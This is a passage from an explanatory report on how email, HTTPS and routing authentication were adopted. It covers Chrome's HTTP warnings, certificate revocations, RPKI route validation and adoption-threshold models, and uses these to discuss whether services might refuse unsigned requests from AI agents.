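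Several exemptions keep the number of warnings low:

- **Private addresses.** Chrome doesn't warn about addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use, or internal names such as intranet/. Thousands of networks use the same address for different devices, so no single owner exists for a certificate authority to validate. An attacker would also have to be on the local network to exploit the connection.
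- **Regularly visited sites.** Once the user has agreed to open a site, Chrome remembers the decision for 15 days and renews it at every visit, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*. Somebody who reads an HTTP news site every morning may see the warning only once.
- **User and employer choice.** The warning has a button to continue to the site, and users can turn the whole setting off. Companies can list HTTP sites that their staff may open without a warning.

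A public site without HTTPS is therefore still reachable. Its regular visitors hardly notice the change, and it loses only the newcomers who leave when they see the warning. A parish newsletter could probably accept that loss, but a shop that depends on new customers is under much more pressure to adopt HTTPS. Most shops already have it, though, because it has been so easy to get for years.

Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP navigations. It found that many of them had not given switching any attention, though it was not especially hard. Some manufacturers had kept their setup pages on HTTP because Chrome blocked HTTPS pages from contacting a device on the home network. Chrome now allows this if the user agrees, so manufacturers can move their setup pages to HTTPS.

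Chrome's strongest measure against missing HTTPS thus came about six years after adoption had levelled off. In 2015, when more than half of page loads used HTTP, the same prompt would have interrupted people constantly, and they would have learned to click through it or changed browser. Thompson and colleagues write that high adoption made stronger measures possible. They also took the plateau as evidence that the remaining sites would not move if Google did nothing. The early pressure came from milder measures that still let people read the page. Similarly, most mail at Gmail already carried some authentication before Google began to refuse bulk mail without it.

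### Stricter rules for failed proof

The new prompt did not change how Chrome treats certificate errors. If the traveller follows a link that begins with https:// and the connection fails, Chrome shows an error and does not try HTTP instead. A website can also use HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) to tell browsers to use only HTTPS on every visit to its domain. Both measures guard against an attacker who can't forge a certificate but blocks the HTTPS connection in the hope that the browser will fall back to HTTP. In February 2017, only 3% of the million sites that Felt and colleagues examined used HSTS.

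Browsers can also penalise the authorities. Any authority on a browser's list can issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless or compromised authority endangers every website. *Mission Accomplished?* (2017) describes Certificate Transparency as one response to such failures. Its public logs record the certificates that authorities issue, and the airline can search the logs for certificates it never requested. Each log returns a signed timestamp, and Chrome requires such timestamps before it accepts a publicly trusted certificate.

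Browsers can block unsafe certificates quickly, as a case from October 2026 shows. On 17 October, a researcher reported that the certificate authority eMudhra had generated eight intermediate keys with almost no randomness, so outsiders could easily work out the private keys and impersonate any website. Mozilla blocked the certificates in Firefox within three hours of receiving the report, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked the keys the same day, without an update or restart, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

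Chrome then removed one of eMudhra's two roots from its list. It restricted the other root less severely, although eMudhra had not convinced Google that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that Chrome would reject certificates under this second root if their earliest log timestamp fell after 16 November 2026, but would still accept older ones. The logs supply the timestamps, so eMudhra could not evade the cutoff by backdating a certificate. Websites that had bought certificates under this root in good faith had time to replace them.

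Chrome can also change the rules for certificates that nobody has misused. On 3 December 2026, in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Google announced plans for Chrome to stop trusting ECDSA P-256 authority keys from 15 March 2027. These signing keys are widely used, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break them. If a website's certificate chain includes such an authority key, visitors will see a full-page warning until the owner installs a certificate from a different chain. The rule doesn't cover the website's own key, although Google strongly encourages owners to replace P-256 keys there too.

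Owners have 102 days to comply, compared with a year's notice for the 2026 prompt. Google can probably set such a short deadline because it needs to deal with relatively few authorities and because many websites now renew their certificates automatically. Google says it has contacted all of the authorities. If a site misses the deadline, its regular visitors will also see a full-page warning, whatever they have agreed to in the past.

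### What HTTPS leaves exposed

The fraudster who registered airl1ne.example can get a free certificate for it. The certificate is accurate, since he does control that domain, so nothing about the connection triggers a warning in Chrome. Aas and colleagues reported in 2019 that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS, many of them with certificates from Let's Encrypt.

Some authorities also sell certificates for which they check business registration documents. This check could in principle distinguish the airline from its imitator, but research found that users did not notice or understand the difference, and the main browsers stopped displaying it prominently. Let's Encrypt used to check Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate, but stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that an authority can't see what a website publishes from day to day, and that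 its only sanction is to cut off the whole domain, even if the problem is one infected advertisement. They would leave policing dangerous content to browsers and search engines, which can judge individual pages.

Fraud of this kind also made the old padlock misleading, because users could take it as a sign that the site was honest. Browsers reduce that confusion by warning about HTTP instead of marking HTTPS sites as secure, but this does not help the traveller spot a misspelled address.

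Pressure from browsers also does little for software that isn't a browser. After the eMudhra report, browsers blocked the keys within days, but many other programs that connect to websites never check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, so they remained exposed until somebody updated them. Even a valid HTTPS connection usually reveals to the network the website's name and roughly how much data it carries.

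The most awkward gap is in domain validation itself. When Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls airline.example, its request travels over the internet without the protection of a certificate. An attacker who diverts traffic meant for the airline's servers can answer that request and obtain a valid certificate for the airline's real domain. In 2019 Let's Encrypt was experimenting with running the same check from several networks at once, so that an attacker would have to divert the traffic from most of them.

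## How networks came to drop routes that contradict signed records

An attacker who wants to divert traffic meant for the airline's servers can falsely announce the airline's addresses to neighbouring networks. The internet is made up of more than 77,000 separately run networks, called autonomous systems (ASes), each with its own number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach, but BGP has no built-in way to check whether a network is entitled to the addresses it announces. Address holders can now sign records that list which networks may announce their blocks. Most of the largest networks drop announcements that contradict such a record, but they still accept announcements for blocks that have no record.

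### How a false announcement diverts traffic

Li, Wan and Chung use the block 129.21.0.0/16 as an example in the slides for their study *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* (2026). The /16 means that all addresses in the block share the first 16 of their 32 bits, so the block holds 65,536 addresses. Its holder runs AS 4385, which announces the block to its neighbours. Each network that passes the announcement on adds its own number, so a distant network might receive the path 1299, 3356, 4385. It would then send traffic for these addresses through AS 1299 and then AS 3356 to AS 4385. The last number on the path is the origin.

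AS 666 can announce the same block. Networks that receive both announcements choose between them partly by path length, so AS 666 tends to capture traffic from networks close to it. It can capture more by announcing a smaller piece, such as 129.21.16.0/20, which holds 4,096 addresses. Routers use the most specific block that contains the destination, so any network that accepts this announcement, however distant, sends AS 666 all its traffic for those addresses. AS 666 can then discard the traffic, inspect it, or answer in the holder's place. The same thing happens if an engineer at AS 666 mistypes a number.

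### Valid, invalid and not found

A Route Origin Authorization (ROA) is a signed record in which an address holder names a block of addresses and the network that may originate it. The holder can also allow that network to announce smaller pieces of the block, down to a stated size. ROAs are part of the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a certificate system that starts from the five regional registries responsible for internet addresses. In the example, the ROA lets AS 4385 announce 129.21.0.0/16 and pieces of it down to /20.

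A network that performs route origin validation (ROV) regularly downloads the ROAs, checks their signatures, and gives its routers the resulting list. A route is valid if an entry covers its address block and matches the origin and the permitted size. It is invalid if entries cover the block but none of them matches. If no entry covers the block, the result is "not found", which some researchers call "unknown".

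| ROA for the block | Announced block | Origin | Result | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 129.21.0.0/16 | AS 4385 | Valid | Accept |
| Yes | 129.21.16.0/24 | AS 4385 | Invalid, piece too small | Drop |
| Yes | 129.21.0.0/16 | AS 666 | Invalid, wrong origin | Drop |
| No | 129.21.0.0/16 | AS 4385 | Not found | Accept |
| No | 129.21.0.0/16 | AS 666 | Not found | Accept |

Without a ROA, the router can't distinguish the holder's route from the impostor's, and it accepts both. An address holder that signs nothing therefore stays connected. In the terms used for agents, networks refuse routes with failed proof (invalid) but accept those with missing proof (not-found).

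Networks can hardly refuse routes that have no signed record at present. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the registry for Asia and the Pacific, reports that 37.7% of IPv4 routes were "not found" in February 2026, meaning that no signed record, or ROA, covered them. A network that dropped these routes would cut its customers off from those parts of the internet, including nearly all of South Korea, where ROAs cover almost no routes, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Chrome's makers faced the same constraint with unencrypted sites until HTTPS was nearly universal.

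Address holders still have a reason to sign. Once AS 4385 publishes its ROA, AS 666's announcement changes from "not found" to "invalid", and validating networks drop it. The ROA protects its holder from impostors, much as a DMARC policy of "reject" protects a domain. An agent's signature doesn't expose impostors this way, so a rule that rejects only failed proof, and not missing proof, gives operators little reason to sign.

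### How many routes have a ROA

On 29 June 2026, 67.43% of announced blocks had a ROA, according to a count by the network company Hurricane Electric cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026). APNIC's figures for February were slightly lower, with 60.3% of IPv4 routes valid and another 2.0% invalid.

As with email and HTTPS, coverage looks higher when measured by traffic. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that 70.3% of the traffic seen by Kentik, a network monitoring company, went to valid routes in spring 2024. At the time, ROA coverage had only just reached half of IPv4 routes.

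### Why estimates of filtering differ

Anyone can count ROAs, because holders publish them. Filtering happens inside a network's own routers, and networks often treat their routing policies as business secrets. Researchers therefore have to infer filtering from where announcements and traffic go, and their estimates of the share of networks that filter range from about 5% to more than 25%.

For *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023), Hlavacek, Shulman and colleagues announced two of their own address blocks in June 2022, each from the same two networks. Their ROAs made each network the rightful origin of one block and an apparent hijacker of the other. They traced the paths traffic took to both blocks, then swapped the ROAs and repeated the test. If the paths split at a network and each led to the block's rightful origin, that network was probably filtering. They concluded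 that more than 27% of the networks they observed filtered at least partly. Most of their measuring devices were in Europe, where filtering is relatively common, so the worldwide share may have been lower.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *RoVista*, tested networks without placing devices inside them. They looked for computers that number all their outgoing packets in a single sequence, and sent packets that seemed to come from these computers to servers in invalid blocks. Each server replied to the computer, which answered and so used up a number. If the computer's network had no route to the invalid block, the answer never arrived, so the server replied again after a few seconds and the computer used up more numbers. The researchers watched the numbering from outside and worked out which networks could reach invalid blocks. Of more than 28,000 networks, 63.8% had some protection, but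 only 12.3% had full protection. Hlavacek and colleagues distrust this technique because few computers still number packets this way and those computers' other traffic disturbs the count.

RoVista also couldn't distinguish networks that filtered routes themselves from those whose provider had already removed the routes. Its successor, which Chung describes in *RoVista+*, often can. Chung's team publishes its own ROAs and can show a contradictory one to a single validator, the software that checks ROAs for a network. The team then watches which networks lose contact. When 94 networks lost contact at the same instant, the team concluded that Comcast, their common provider, had filtered the routes.

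APNIC measures users instead of networks. It uses online advertisements to test whether people's devices can reach an address behind an invalid route.

| Measurement | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hlavacek and colleagues | June 2022 | about 2,300 networks | 27% filter, at least partly |
| RoVista | to September 2023 | 28,000 networks | 12.3% fully protected, 63.8% at least partly |
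| RoVista+ | since May 2025 | 21,827 networks | 13% protected, 5% filter themselves |
| APNIC | February 2026 | users' devices | 26.6% behind filtering |

Some networks also filter selectively, so two sound measurements can give different results. Hlavacek and colleagues classed the large US carrier Zayo as filtering in 2022, while APNIC's data from the same week showed it accepting nearly all invalid routes. Both were probably right. According to Madory, Zayo began rejecting invalid routes from other large networks in 2022 but kept accepting them from its own customers until April 2024. One of APNIC's test routes had probably entered Zayo's network through a customer. The two methods gave different results for 260 of the 1,231 networks in both datasets.

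The spread of invalid routes may be a better measure of what filtering achieves than the number of networks that filter. Madory counted how many public observation points had each invalid route in their tables. The average per route fell from 82.5 at the start of 2022 to 62.5 in April 2024, a decline of 24%. Madory cautions that the data are noisy because the set of invalid routes keeps changing. In 2026 Kentik wrote that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

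### How large networks protect the others

A small network usually pays a transit provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, and that provider may pay a larger one. The tier-1 providers at the top are about fifteen companies that exchange traffic with one another and pay nobody for transit. Most long-distance routes pass through them. If a tier-1 provider drops AS 666's announcement, its customers never receive the false route from it, even if they don't check ROAs themselves.

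Hlavacek and colleagues estimated this effect by mapping the 2,156 networks in their data and deleting the links that an invalid route could no longer use, which reduced the number of links from 3,810 to 1,974. The longest path an invalid route could take shrank by almost 40% on average, and links through filtering tier-1 providers accounted for 30% of that reduction. However, 1,315 networks remained connected in one group, through which an invalid route could still spread. At the time, there was direct evidence of filtering for nine tier-1 providers and none for four others.

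Internet exchanges, where many networks meet to swap traffic, contribute much less. Large exchanges run a shared server that passes on route announcements and drops invalid ones, but big networks often bypass it by connecting directly. At the five largest exchanges in the study, an average direct connection carried 3.4 times as many paths as an average connection through the server. Between 27% and 40% of the paths across those exchanges led to the wrong origin, even though all five exchanges filtered on their servers.

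Transit providers have a commercial reason to filter because they are paid to carry traffic, and a hijack takes it away from them. That reason is weaker when the invalid route comes from a paying customer, who may complain or leave if the provider drops it. This is probably why Zayo treated its customers more leniently for so long. Madory found that by May 2024 only one top-rank provider was still not rejecting invalid routes.

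Not every large network drops all invalid routes. Herdes (2026) tested whether large networks accept invalid routes for extremely small address blocks, down to a single address, which some customers want to announce to steer their traffic. Cogent, Verizon, Arelion and NTT were among those that rejected the test routes, but Lumen accepted the IPv4 ones.

A content delivery network that checked agents' signatures could protect the sites it serves in the same way, but it too would be reluctant to refuse requests that its customers want.

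### Why signing ran ahead of filtering

APNIC attributes the gap to the different risks of creating ROAs and filtering routes. An address holder can create a ROA using well-established tools, with little risk and a clear benefit. A network that starts filtering may drop a legitimate route and lose its customers' traffic. It may also have old systems that don't keep customers' ROAs consistent with their routes. Filtering rates vary by region, from 61.3% of tested devices in the area served by ARIN, the North American registry, to 13.2% in APNIC's.

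ARIN asks networks to accept a lengthy legal agreement before they use its ROAs, because it fears lawsuits if its data cause harm. Madory reports that some networks refuse, so ROAs published through ARIN protect their holders slightly less.

Signing can also spread quickly because one organisation can sign for many. Between April and July 2026, ROA coverage of China's routes rose from 4% to 81%. Kentik traces this to CNNIC, the national registry, which published ROAs for the country's main internet providers. The number of authorised combinations of block, origin and size grew from 2,336 to 95,535 in three and a half months, and a single ROA contained almost 20,000 of them. Coverage across the APNIC region rose from 55% to 77%, so China probably accounts for part of the worldwide rise since February.

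No foreign network had threatened to drop China's unsigned routes. A central body that controlled the records got most of the country's routes signed within weeks, which tens of thousands of separate address holders could not have arranged among themselves. But the figures cover only signing and do not show that Chinese networks have begun to filter, which requires each network to change its own routers.

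Governments elsewhere have put milder pressure on providers. In June 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed that broadband providers write plans for securing their routing and that the nine largest report on their progress. The proposal did not call for providers to refuse unsigned routes.

### Most invalid routes come from honest networks

The number of invalid blocks fell slowly, from 7,989 in January 2023 to 6,802 in July 2024, even as ROA coverage grew by nine percentage points. Li, Wan and Chung examined all 42,654 invalid blocks that appeared in those eighteen months and attributed 96.9% to misconfiguration. The problem seems to persist, since APNIC's more recent count for IPv4 rose between February 2025 and February 2026.

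Earlier methods already explained 83.1% of the cases. In many of these, the rightful network announced too small a piece, or the ROA named another network belonging to the same company. Li, Wan and Chung added two causes that are hard to see in routing data:

- **Leased addresses.** IPv4 addresses are scarce, so companies rent them, but the owner usually keeps control of the ROA. In July 2023, AS 49870 announced a rented block whose ROA still named AS 51722, the previous tenant. To a validating router, the new tenant looked exactly like a hijacker.
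- **Hidden transit.** A company that protects websites against floods of traffic may announce a customer's block under its own number and pass on the cleaned traffic through a private tunnel. If the customer forgets to add the protector to its ROA, the announcement is invalid.

The figure of 96.9% rests partly on inference. For the hardest cases, the researchers identified networks that seemed to lease out addresses or provide hidden transit to at least five customers, and assumed that invalid routes involving them were mistakes. A hijack of a rented block could therefore be counted as a mistake. But when the researchers tested their method on 208 invalid blocks announced by known hijackers, it classed none as mistakes. They also contacted 174 network operators whose routes had been flagged as hijacks by detection systems, and all confirmed a misconfiguration. The study used snapshots taken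 every four hours, so it probably missed some short attacks. Even so, a network that drops an invalid route is much more likely to be refusing an honest party than an attacker.

Most of those honest parties hardly notice when their routes are dropped. Over 85% of the invalid blocks had another route in July 2024, often because a larger block with a valid or missing ROA contained them. CableLabs' *Exploring the Hidden Causes and Security Risks of RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* (2026), a summary by one of the three researchers, reports that 3.1% of invalid blocks lost contact with at least one measurement point. Another 18.5% stayed reachable by an unintended path, which sometimes bypassed the company that was supposed to filter out attacks. When an airline refuses an agent's request, however, the agent's only alternative is to hand the task back to the traveller.

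The party harmed by an incorrect record often can't correct it. A tenant has to ask the owner, sometimes through a broker, and five of the eight brokers interviewed had no automatic monitoring of ROAs. Three of eight internet providers said their routing staff sometimes announced blocks before another team had updated the ROAs. According to the researchers' slides, owners fix mistakes quickly only when a block becomes unreachable, and Chung finds that a corrected ROA takes another one to two hours to take full effect. AI agents could have the same problem if one company's agent depends on another company's record of what a user has permitted.

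Mistakes in signed records, and break-ins to the accounts that control them, can take whole networks offline. North Korea caused a national outage when it misconfigured a ROA for its four blocks. In January 2024 an intruder logged into Orange España's registry account with the password "ripeadmin" and changed its ROAs so that many of its routes became invalid. Madory reports that one route's reach fell below 20%. A holder that had never signed a ROA could have suffered the same attack, since the intruder could have created false ones in its name.

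Networks seem to apply the rule less strictly to honest parties. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced IPv6 traffic towards invalid blocks between April and July 2026. Among blocks with no alternative route, those whose invalid status had an innocent explanation remained much more widely reachable than those without one. The researchers suggest that some operators let such routes through to keep people connected, but they did not ask the operators, and the pattern might also reflect which providers these blocks use.

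### What origin validation leaves exposed

AS 666 can still hijack any block without a ROA. It can also hijack a signed block by forging the origin and announcing the path 666, 4385, as though AS 4385 were its neighbour. The last number matches the ROA, so the route is valid. This longer path may lose to the genuine one, but the example ROA permits pieces down to /20. If AS 4385 announces only the whole /16, AS 666 can announce a /20 with the forged origin, and routers will prefer it. APNIC therefore advises holders to permit only the sizes they need.

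Validation doesn't catch route leaks either, because the origin on every leaked route is correct. *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025) defines a leak as a network passing on a genuine announcement beyond its intended scope. For example, a small company that buys transit from two providers might accidentally offer each of them a path to the other, and a large share of their traffic could then cross the company's low-capacity connection.

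RPKI validation stops an attacker who announces a signed address block under his own network number, but a competent attacker can forge the origin. Much of the benefit so far has probably come from containing accidents. A contributor to the mailing list of NANOG (2026), the North American network operators' group, overstated these limits by saying that RPKI "does nothing to stop attackers" and only prevents some configuration mistakes.

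Partial filtering can also hide a hijack from its victims. Suppose a hotel's provider drops AS 666's false announcement for a /20, so the hotel's network receives only the genuine route to the /16. The provider forwards the hotel's traffic along that route, but the next network on it doesn't filter. That network has accepted the false /20 and sends the traffic to AS 666.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, simulated stealthy hijacks across the internet's known networks and found an overall success rate of 14.1%. They also collected 318 probable incidents from two months of routing data in early 2025, although some looked like poor configuration. They stress that filtering makes these attacks harder to notice but doesn't create the weakness, since the same traffic would be open to hijacking without it. APNIC's *Understanding stealthy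 BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025) expects filtering to remain partial for the next decade.

Networks can use a newer record, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), to check a route's path for forged origins and leaks. Each network signs a list of its transit providers. If AS 4385 lists only AS 3356, a network that receives the path 666, 4385 can see that AS 666 is not an authorised provider and can often reject the route. The same check can detect a leak in which a small company offers one provider's routes to another.

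ASPA is at a very early stage. In a review for APNIC (2026), the engineer Job Snijders counted 556 networks with such records at the end of 2025, about 0.5% of all networks, up from 87 a year earlier. The European registry began to support the records in 2025, ARIN had done so by January 2026, and APNIC planned to follow by the middle of the year. Snijders thought the standard might appear in late 2026. ASPA also depends on networks choosing to sign. If AS 4385 publishes no list of its providers, there is no list to check AS 666 against.

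## Why services and senders wait for each other, and what tips them

The operator of the traveller's assistant would pay for the work of signing requests and gain very little, because the airline still accepts unsigned ones. Hardly any agents sign, so an airline that refused unsigned requests would turn nearly all of them away. Each does better to wait for the other. Stajano, Jenkinson and colleagues (2014), in *Bootstrapping Adoption of the Pico Password Replacement System*, describe the same problem for Pico, a device meant to replace passwords. People won't buy it until it logs them into websites, which won't support it until people own it.

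Engineers often call this a chicken-and-egg problem, but Thaler and Aboba (2008) argue in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* that a lack of users is only a symptom. In their case studies, protocols spread most easily when the people who have to install them also gain the most from them. With signed agent requests, the operator does the work while the airline gets much of the benefit through less fraud. If the airline refuses unsigned requests, the operator has a reason to sign, because its agents can't use the airline's service otherwise.

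### A model of the two thresholds

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an airline would earn L from legitimate agents if it served them all, and that a share s of this business arrives signed. If it refuses requests with missing proof, it loses the unsigned part, L(1 − s). In return it avoids harm worth H, such as fraud, disputed charges and the staff time needed to undo unwanted bookings. Refusing pays when H > L(1 − s), so the airline's threshold is

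s* = 1 − H/L.

With H = 5 and L = 100, s* is 0.95, so the airline waits until operators sign 95% of its legitimate agent business. A gift card shop might do the same amount of business with agents but avoid harm of 60 by refusing unsigned requests, so it would wait only until 40% is signed. A service whose H exceeds its L refuses unsigned requests even when nobody signs.

An operator gains V if its agents can reach every service they need. A share r of that value lies behind services that refuse unsigned agents but accept signed ones. United's ban doesn't count towards r, since a signature wouldn't restore access. If signing costs C, the operator signs when rV > C, so its threshold is

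r* = C/V.

With C = 2 and V = 50, r* is 0.04. A single large service could be enough.

In this example, the operator would sign once 4% of its access was at stake, while the airline would wait until signing reached 95%. Making signatures cheaper would not get the operator to sign while r is zero, because a service must first start refusing unsigned requests. The airline's reluctance now is also weak evidence of how it would behave later. When nobody signs, refusing unsigned requests means giving up 100 to avoid a harm of 5, but when everybody signs, the airline can avoid the same harm without that loss.

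H and L are hard to estimate. H includes only the harm that refusal prevents, and fraudsters can sign requests with their own keys. If that cuts the gift card shop's H from 60 to 30, its threshold rises from 40% to 70%. L depends on what refused customers do next. The airline loses little if the traveller comes back and changes the flight herself, but it loses a fare if her assistant books with a rival. If the airline can't reliably recognise unsigned agents, it must also count the human passengers it turns away by mistake.

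### Ten services, two outcomes

Suppose there are ten services, all equally important to operators. Some operators need access more than others, and each service that starts refusing unsigned requests leads operators with another 10% of the legitimate traffic to sign. Service 1 suffers more harm from unsigned agents than it earns from legitimate ones, so it refuses at once. Services 2 to 10 refuse when the signed share of legitimate traffic exceeds 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, up to 85%. Service 1's refusal raises the share to 10%, which is enough for service 2. Service 2's refusal raises it to 20%, which is enough for service 3, and so on until all ten refuse.

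If service 3's threshold were 25% instead of 15%, and the others were unchanged, refusal would stop spreading after the first two services. For an L of 100, the higher threshold means that refusing would avoid harm of 75 instead of 85. Services 1 and 2 would still refuse, raising the signing share to 20%, but every other service needs at least 25%. Those eight would keep accepting unsigned agents, although the average threshold of services 2 to 10 would have risen only from 45% to about 46%. Average attitudes towards refusal are therefore a poor guide to whether it will spread.

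In *Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, Goldberg (2012) traces models of this kind to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 work, among others. She calls a group of early adopters that can start the process a "seed set". In the stalled example, any one of the eight holdouts could restart the process by refusing unsigned requests before its own threshold is reached.

Service 3 could even do so at a profit. If it looks only at today's traffic, of which 20% is signed, it would lose 80 by refusing and avoid harm of 75, so it holds back. But its own refusal would raise the signing share to 30% and cut the loss to 70, so a service that considers how operators will react refuses. However, operators take time to react, and a rival can win the customers in the meantime. A receiver as large as Gmail, or a content delivery network, has more reason to think ahead because its decision alone changes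 what many senders do.

The outcome also depends on how the operators' thresholds differ. If every operator had the 4% threshold from the earlier example, they would all sign once service 1 refused unsigned requests, and the other nine services could then do the same without turning any operator away.

### Why authentication is hard to start

The comparison between H and L(1 − s) comes from an argument in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006). Ozment and Schechter assume that a user adopts a technology once its benefit, which grows with the number of adopters, exceeds its cost. They show that authentication has an additional problem. As long as some honest senders don't sign, a receiver can't tell whether an unsigned message is honest or forged. Accepting all unsigned messages gives up the main benefit of authentication, while rejecting them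 all cuts the receiver off from everyone who hasn't adopted it. Receivers therefore start rejecting unsigned messages only when the benefit outweighs the loss of contact.

Ozment and Schechter also describe a way around the problem. A sender can publish a statement that it always signs, in a place where forgers can't change it. The receiver can then reject an unsigned message in that sender's name as if its signature had failed, and still accept unsigned messages from other senders. Strict DMARC policies, ROAs and HSTS all work roughly like this.

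The method works less well for agents, because an unsigned request need not name any operator whose statement the airline could look up.

Even where the method works, it puts little pressure on senders. Clayton (2013) reports in *Overview of Economic Models* that providers with 70% of mailboxes adopted DMARC "almost overnight". But few domain owners published a DMARC record in the following years, because their mail was delivered without one.

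Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a technology adopted: require everyone to use it, require only some to use it, bundle it with another useful technology, make it worthwhile within a single organisation, get a group to adopt it together, or subsidise it. HTTPS shows how a partial requirement can fall short. Visa and Mastercard made online merchants use it, but in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for 40 million registered .com names. A certificate could cost almost $1,000. Most other sites adopted HTTPS later, after certificates had become free.

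Subsidies and legal requirements have a mixed record too. According to Clayton, the registry for Sweden's .se domains made use of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records, jump overnight by charging less for domains that had it. But *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) finds that few government measures did much to spread IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, while Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it.

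### Competition can push either way

In 2011, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg used simulations in *Let the Market Drive Deployment* to study whether competition could spread a stronger form of routing security, in which networks check the whole path of a route. In their proposal, all networks still accept unsigned routes, but those that have adopted the protocol prefer a fully signed path when two paths are otherwise equally good. This moves traffic towards providers that sign, which can increase their income because providers are paid to carry their customers' traffic.

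In each round of the simulation, a provider adopted the protocol if it expected its customer traffic to grow by more than a set percentage, which represented the cost of adopting and was 5% in the main example. The ten initial adopters were five content companies, including Google and Facebook, and five of the best-connected transit providers. They made up less than 0.03% of about 36,000 networks. By the end, 85% of networks had adopted the protocol and 65% of paths were secure.

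For example, AS 8359 and AS 13789 offered the US carrier Sprint equally good routes to the same small network, and Sprint was using AS 8359. AS 13789 adopted the protocol to win the traffic. By the fourth round, AS 8359 had lost 3% of its original customer traffic to competitors that had adopted it, so it adopted the protocol too. Its traffic then rose to more than 125% of the original level, but the gain had disappeared by about round 15, when most providers had adopted the protocol. Providers that never adopted it lost 13% of their traffic on average.

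The result of 85% depends heavily on low costs and on providers upgrading their small customers. When the researchers raised the required gain to 50%, even starting with the 200 best-connected networks brought in only 53% of all networks. Of these, 96% were small networks that their providers had upgraded, so competition accounted for very little of the adoption. A fifth of providers never adopted the protocol, even when it was cheap, because they had no rivals for their traffic. The researchers also found that at least 10% of providers could have a reason to switch it off again for some destinations.

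Randy Bush, a network engineer, disputed the economics in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (2011). He argued that traffic between providers often costs more than it earns, and that the few providers that tried to influence their traffic usually wanted to reduce it. He expected networks to adopt routing security for the security itself. Schapira (2011) replied that adoption has to affect traffic, because checking paths is pointless unless a network uses the results to choose its routes. Bush answered that networks don't have to use the results that way. The same question arises for agents, because an airline that verifies signatures but treats all requests alike gives operators no competitive reason to sign.

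*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013) later found that starting with second-rank providers improved security more than starting with the largest ones. In its scenarios where the largest adopted first, attacks led networks to abandon most of their signed routes for false unsigned ones. The predicted cascade has not happened, and even ASPA, a lighter method of checking paths, has hardly spread. The forecast depended on ten large networks going first, so the lack of a cascade doesn't refute it, but does suggest that recruiting those networks may be the main difficulty.

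In the simulation, adopters attract traffic, so competition spreads the protocol. Competition could also spread it among agent operators, since an assistant that completes more bookings should win more users. But competition discourages services from refusing unsigned requests, because rivals can pick up the business they turn away.

When competitors risk losing customers by making a change, Thaler recommends that someone get them to make it at about the same time. On World IPv6 Day, competing companies switched on IPv6 together and planned to switch it off at the end of the day. Some found no problems and left it on. Airlines could test refusing unsigned agents in a similar way, but an agreement among competitors to turn customers away would probably attract more legal scrutiny.

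A service can also prepare without taking commercial risk. Thaler describes Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets network equipment report congestion without discarding data. Early use crashed some home routers. From the late 2000s, Windows and Linux servers used it only when the other side asked, and support among the top million web servers grew from almost nothing in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. An airline could likewise start by checking signatures on the requests that have them. This wouldn't put pressure on operators, but the airline would learn how much of its agent traffic is signed, which it needs to know before it can safely refuse the rest.

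### The three records compared

| | Email | HTTPS | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who refused** | Gmail and Yahoo from 2024, Microsoft from 2025 | Chrome, with a label on all HTTP pages in 2018 and a permission prompt in 2026 | Nearly all of the largest transit providers by 2024 |
| **Missing or failed proof** | Both, for bulk mail | Both, but users can click past the prompt | Failed only |
| **Adoption at that moment** | Most mail at Gmail had SPF or DKIM; 29% of top domains had DMARC records in 2023 | 76% of Chrome traffic on Android at the label; at least 95% on Windows before the prompt | About half of IPv4 routes |
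| **Who bore the cost** | Bulk senders and mailing lists | Site owners, and visitors who saw warnings | Address holders, and networks that dropped legitimate routes |
| **What made compliance cheap** | Help from mailing companies; a policy of "none" was enough | Free certificates that hosting companies could install | Registry tools; one body could sign for many holders |

The model fits the caution of mailbox providers and browsers, which acted against traffic without proof only after most traffic had it. Traffic is the right measure of adoption here because a receiver that refuses traffic without proof loses messages or page views. Google's DMARC requirement would have looked reckless if adoption were measured by domains. Google also limited its losses by phasing in its rules and applying the strictest only to bulk senders. For those senders, r was large because so many of their customers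 used Gmail, and C was small because Google accepted the weakest DMARC policy.

The model also explains why networks still accept routes without a ROA. In February 2026, 37.7% of IPv4 routes lacked one. If all routes were equally valuable, a network that refused these would lose 37.7% of the value of reaching the whole internet, so it would refuse them only if doing so prevented more harm than that. The share would be somewhat lower if measured by traffic, but no network is likely to think hijacks do it nearly that much harm.

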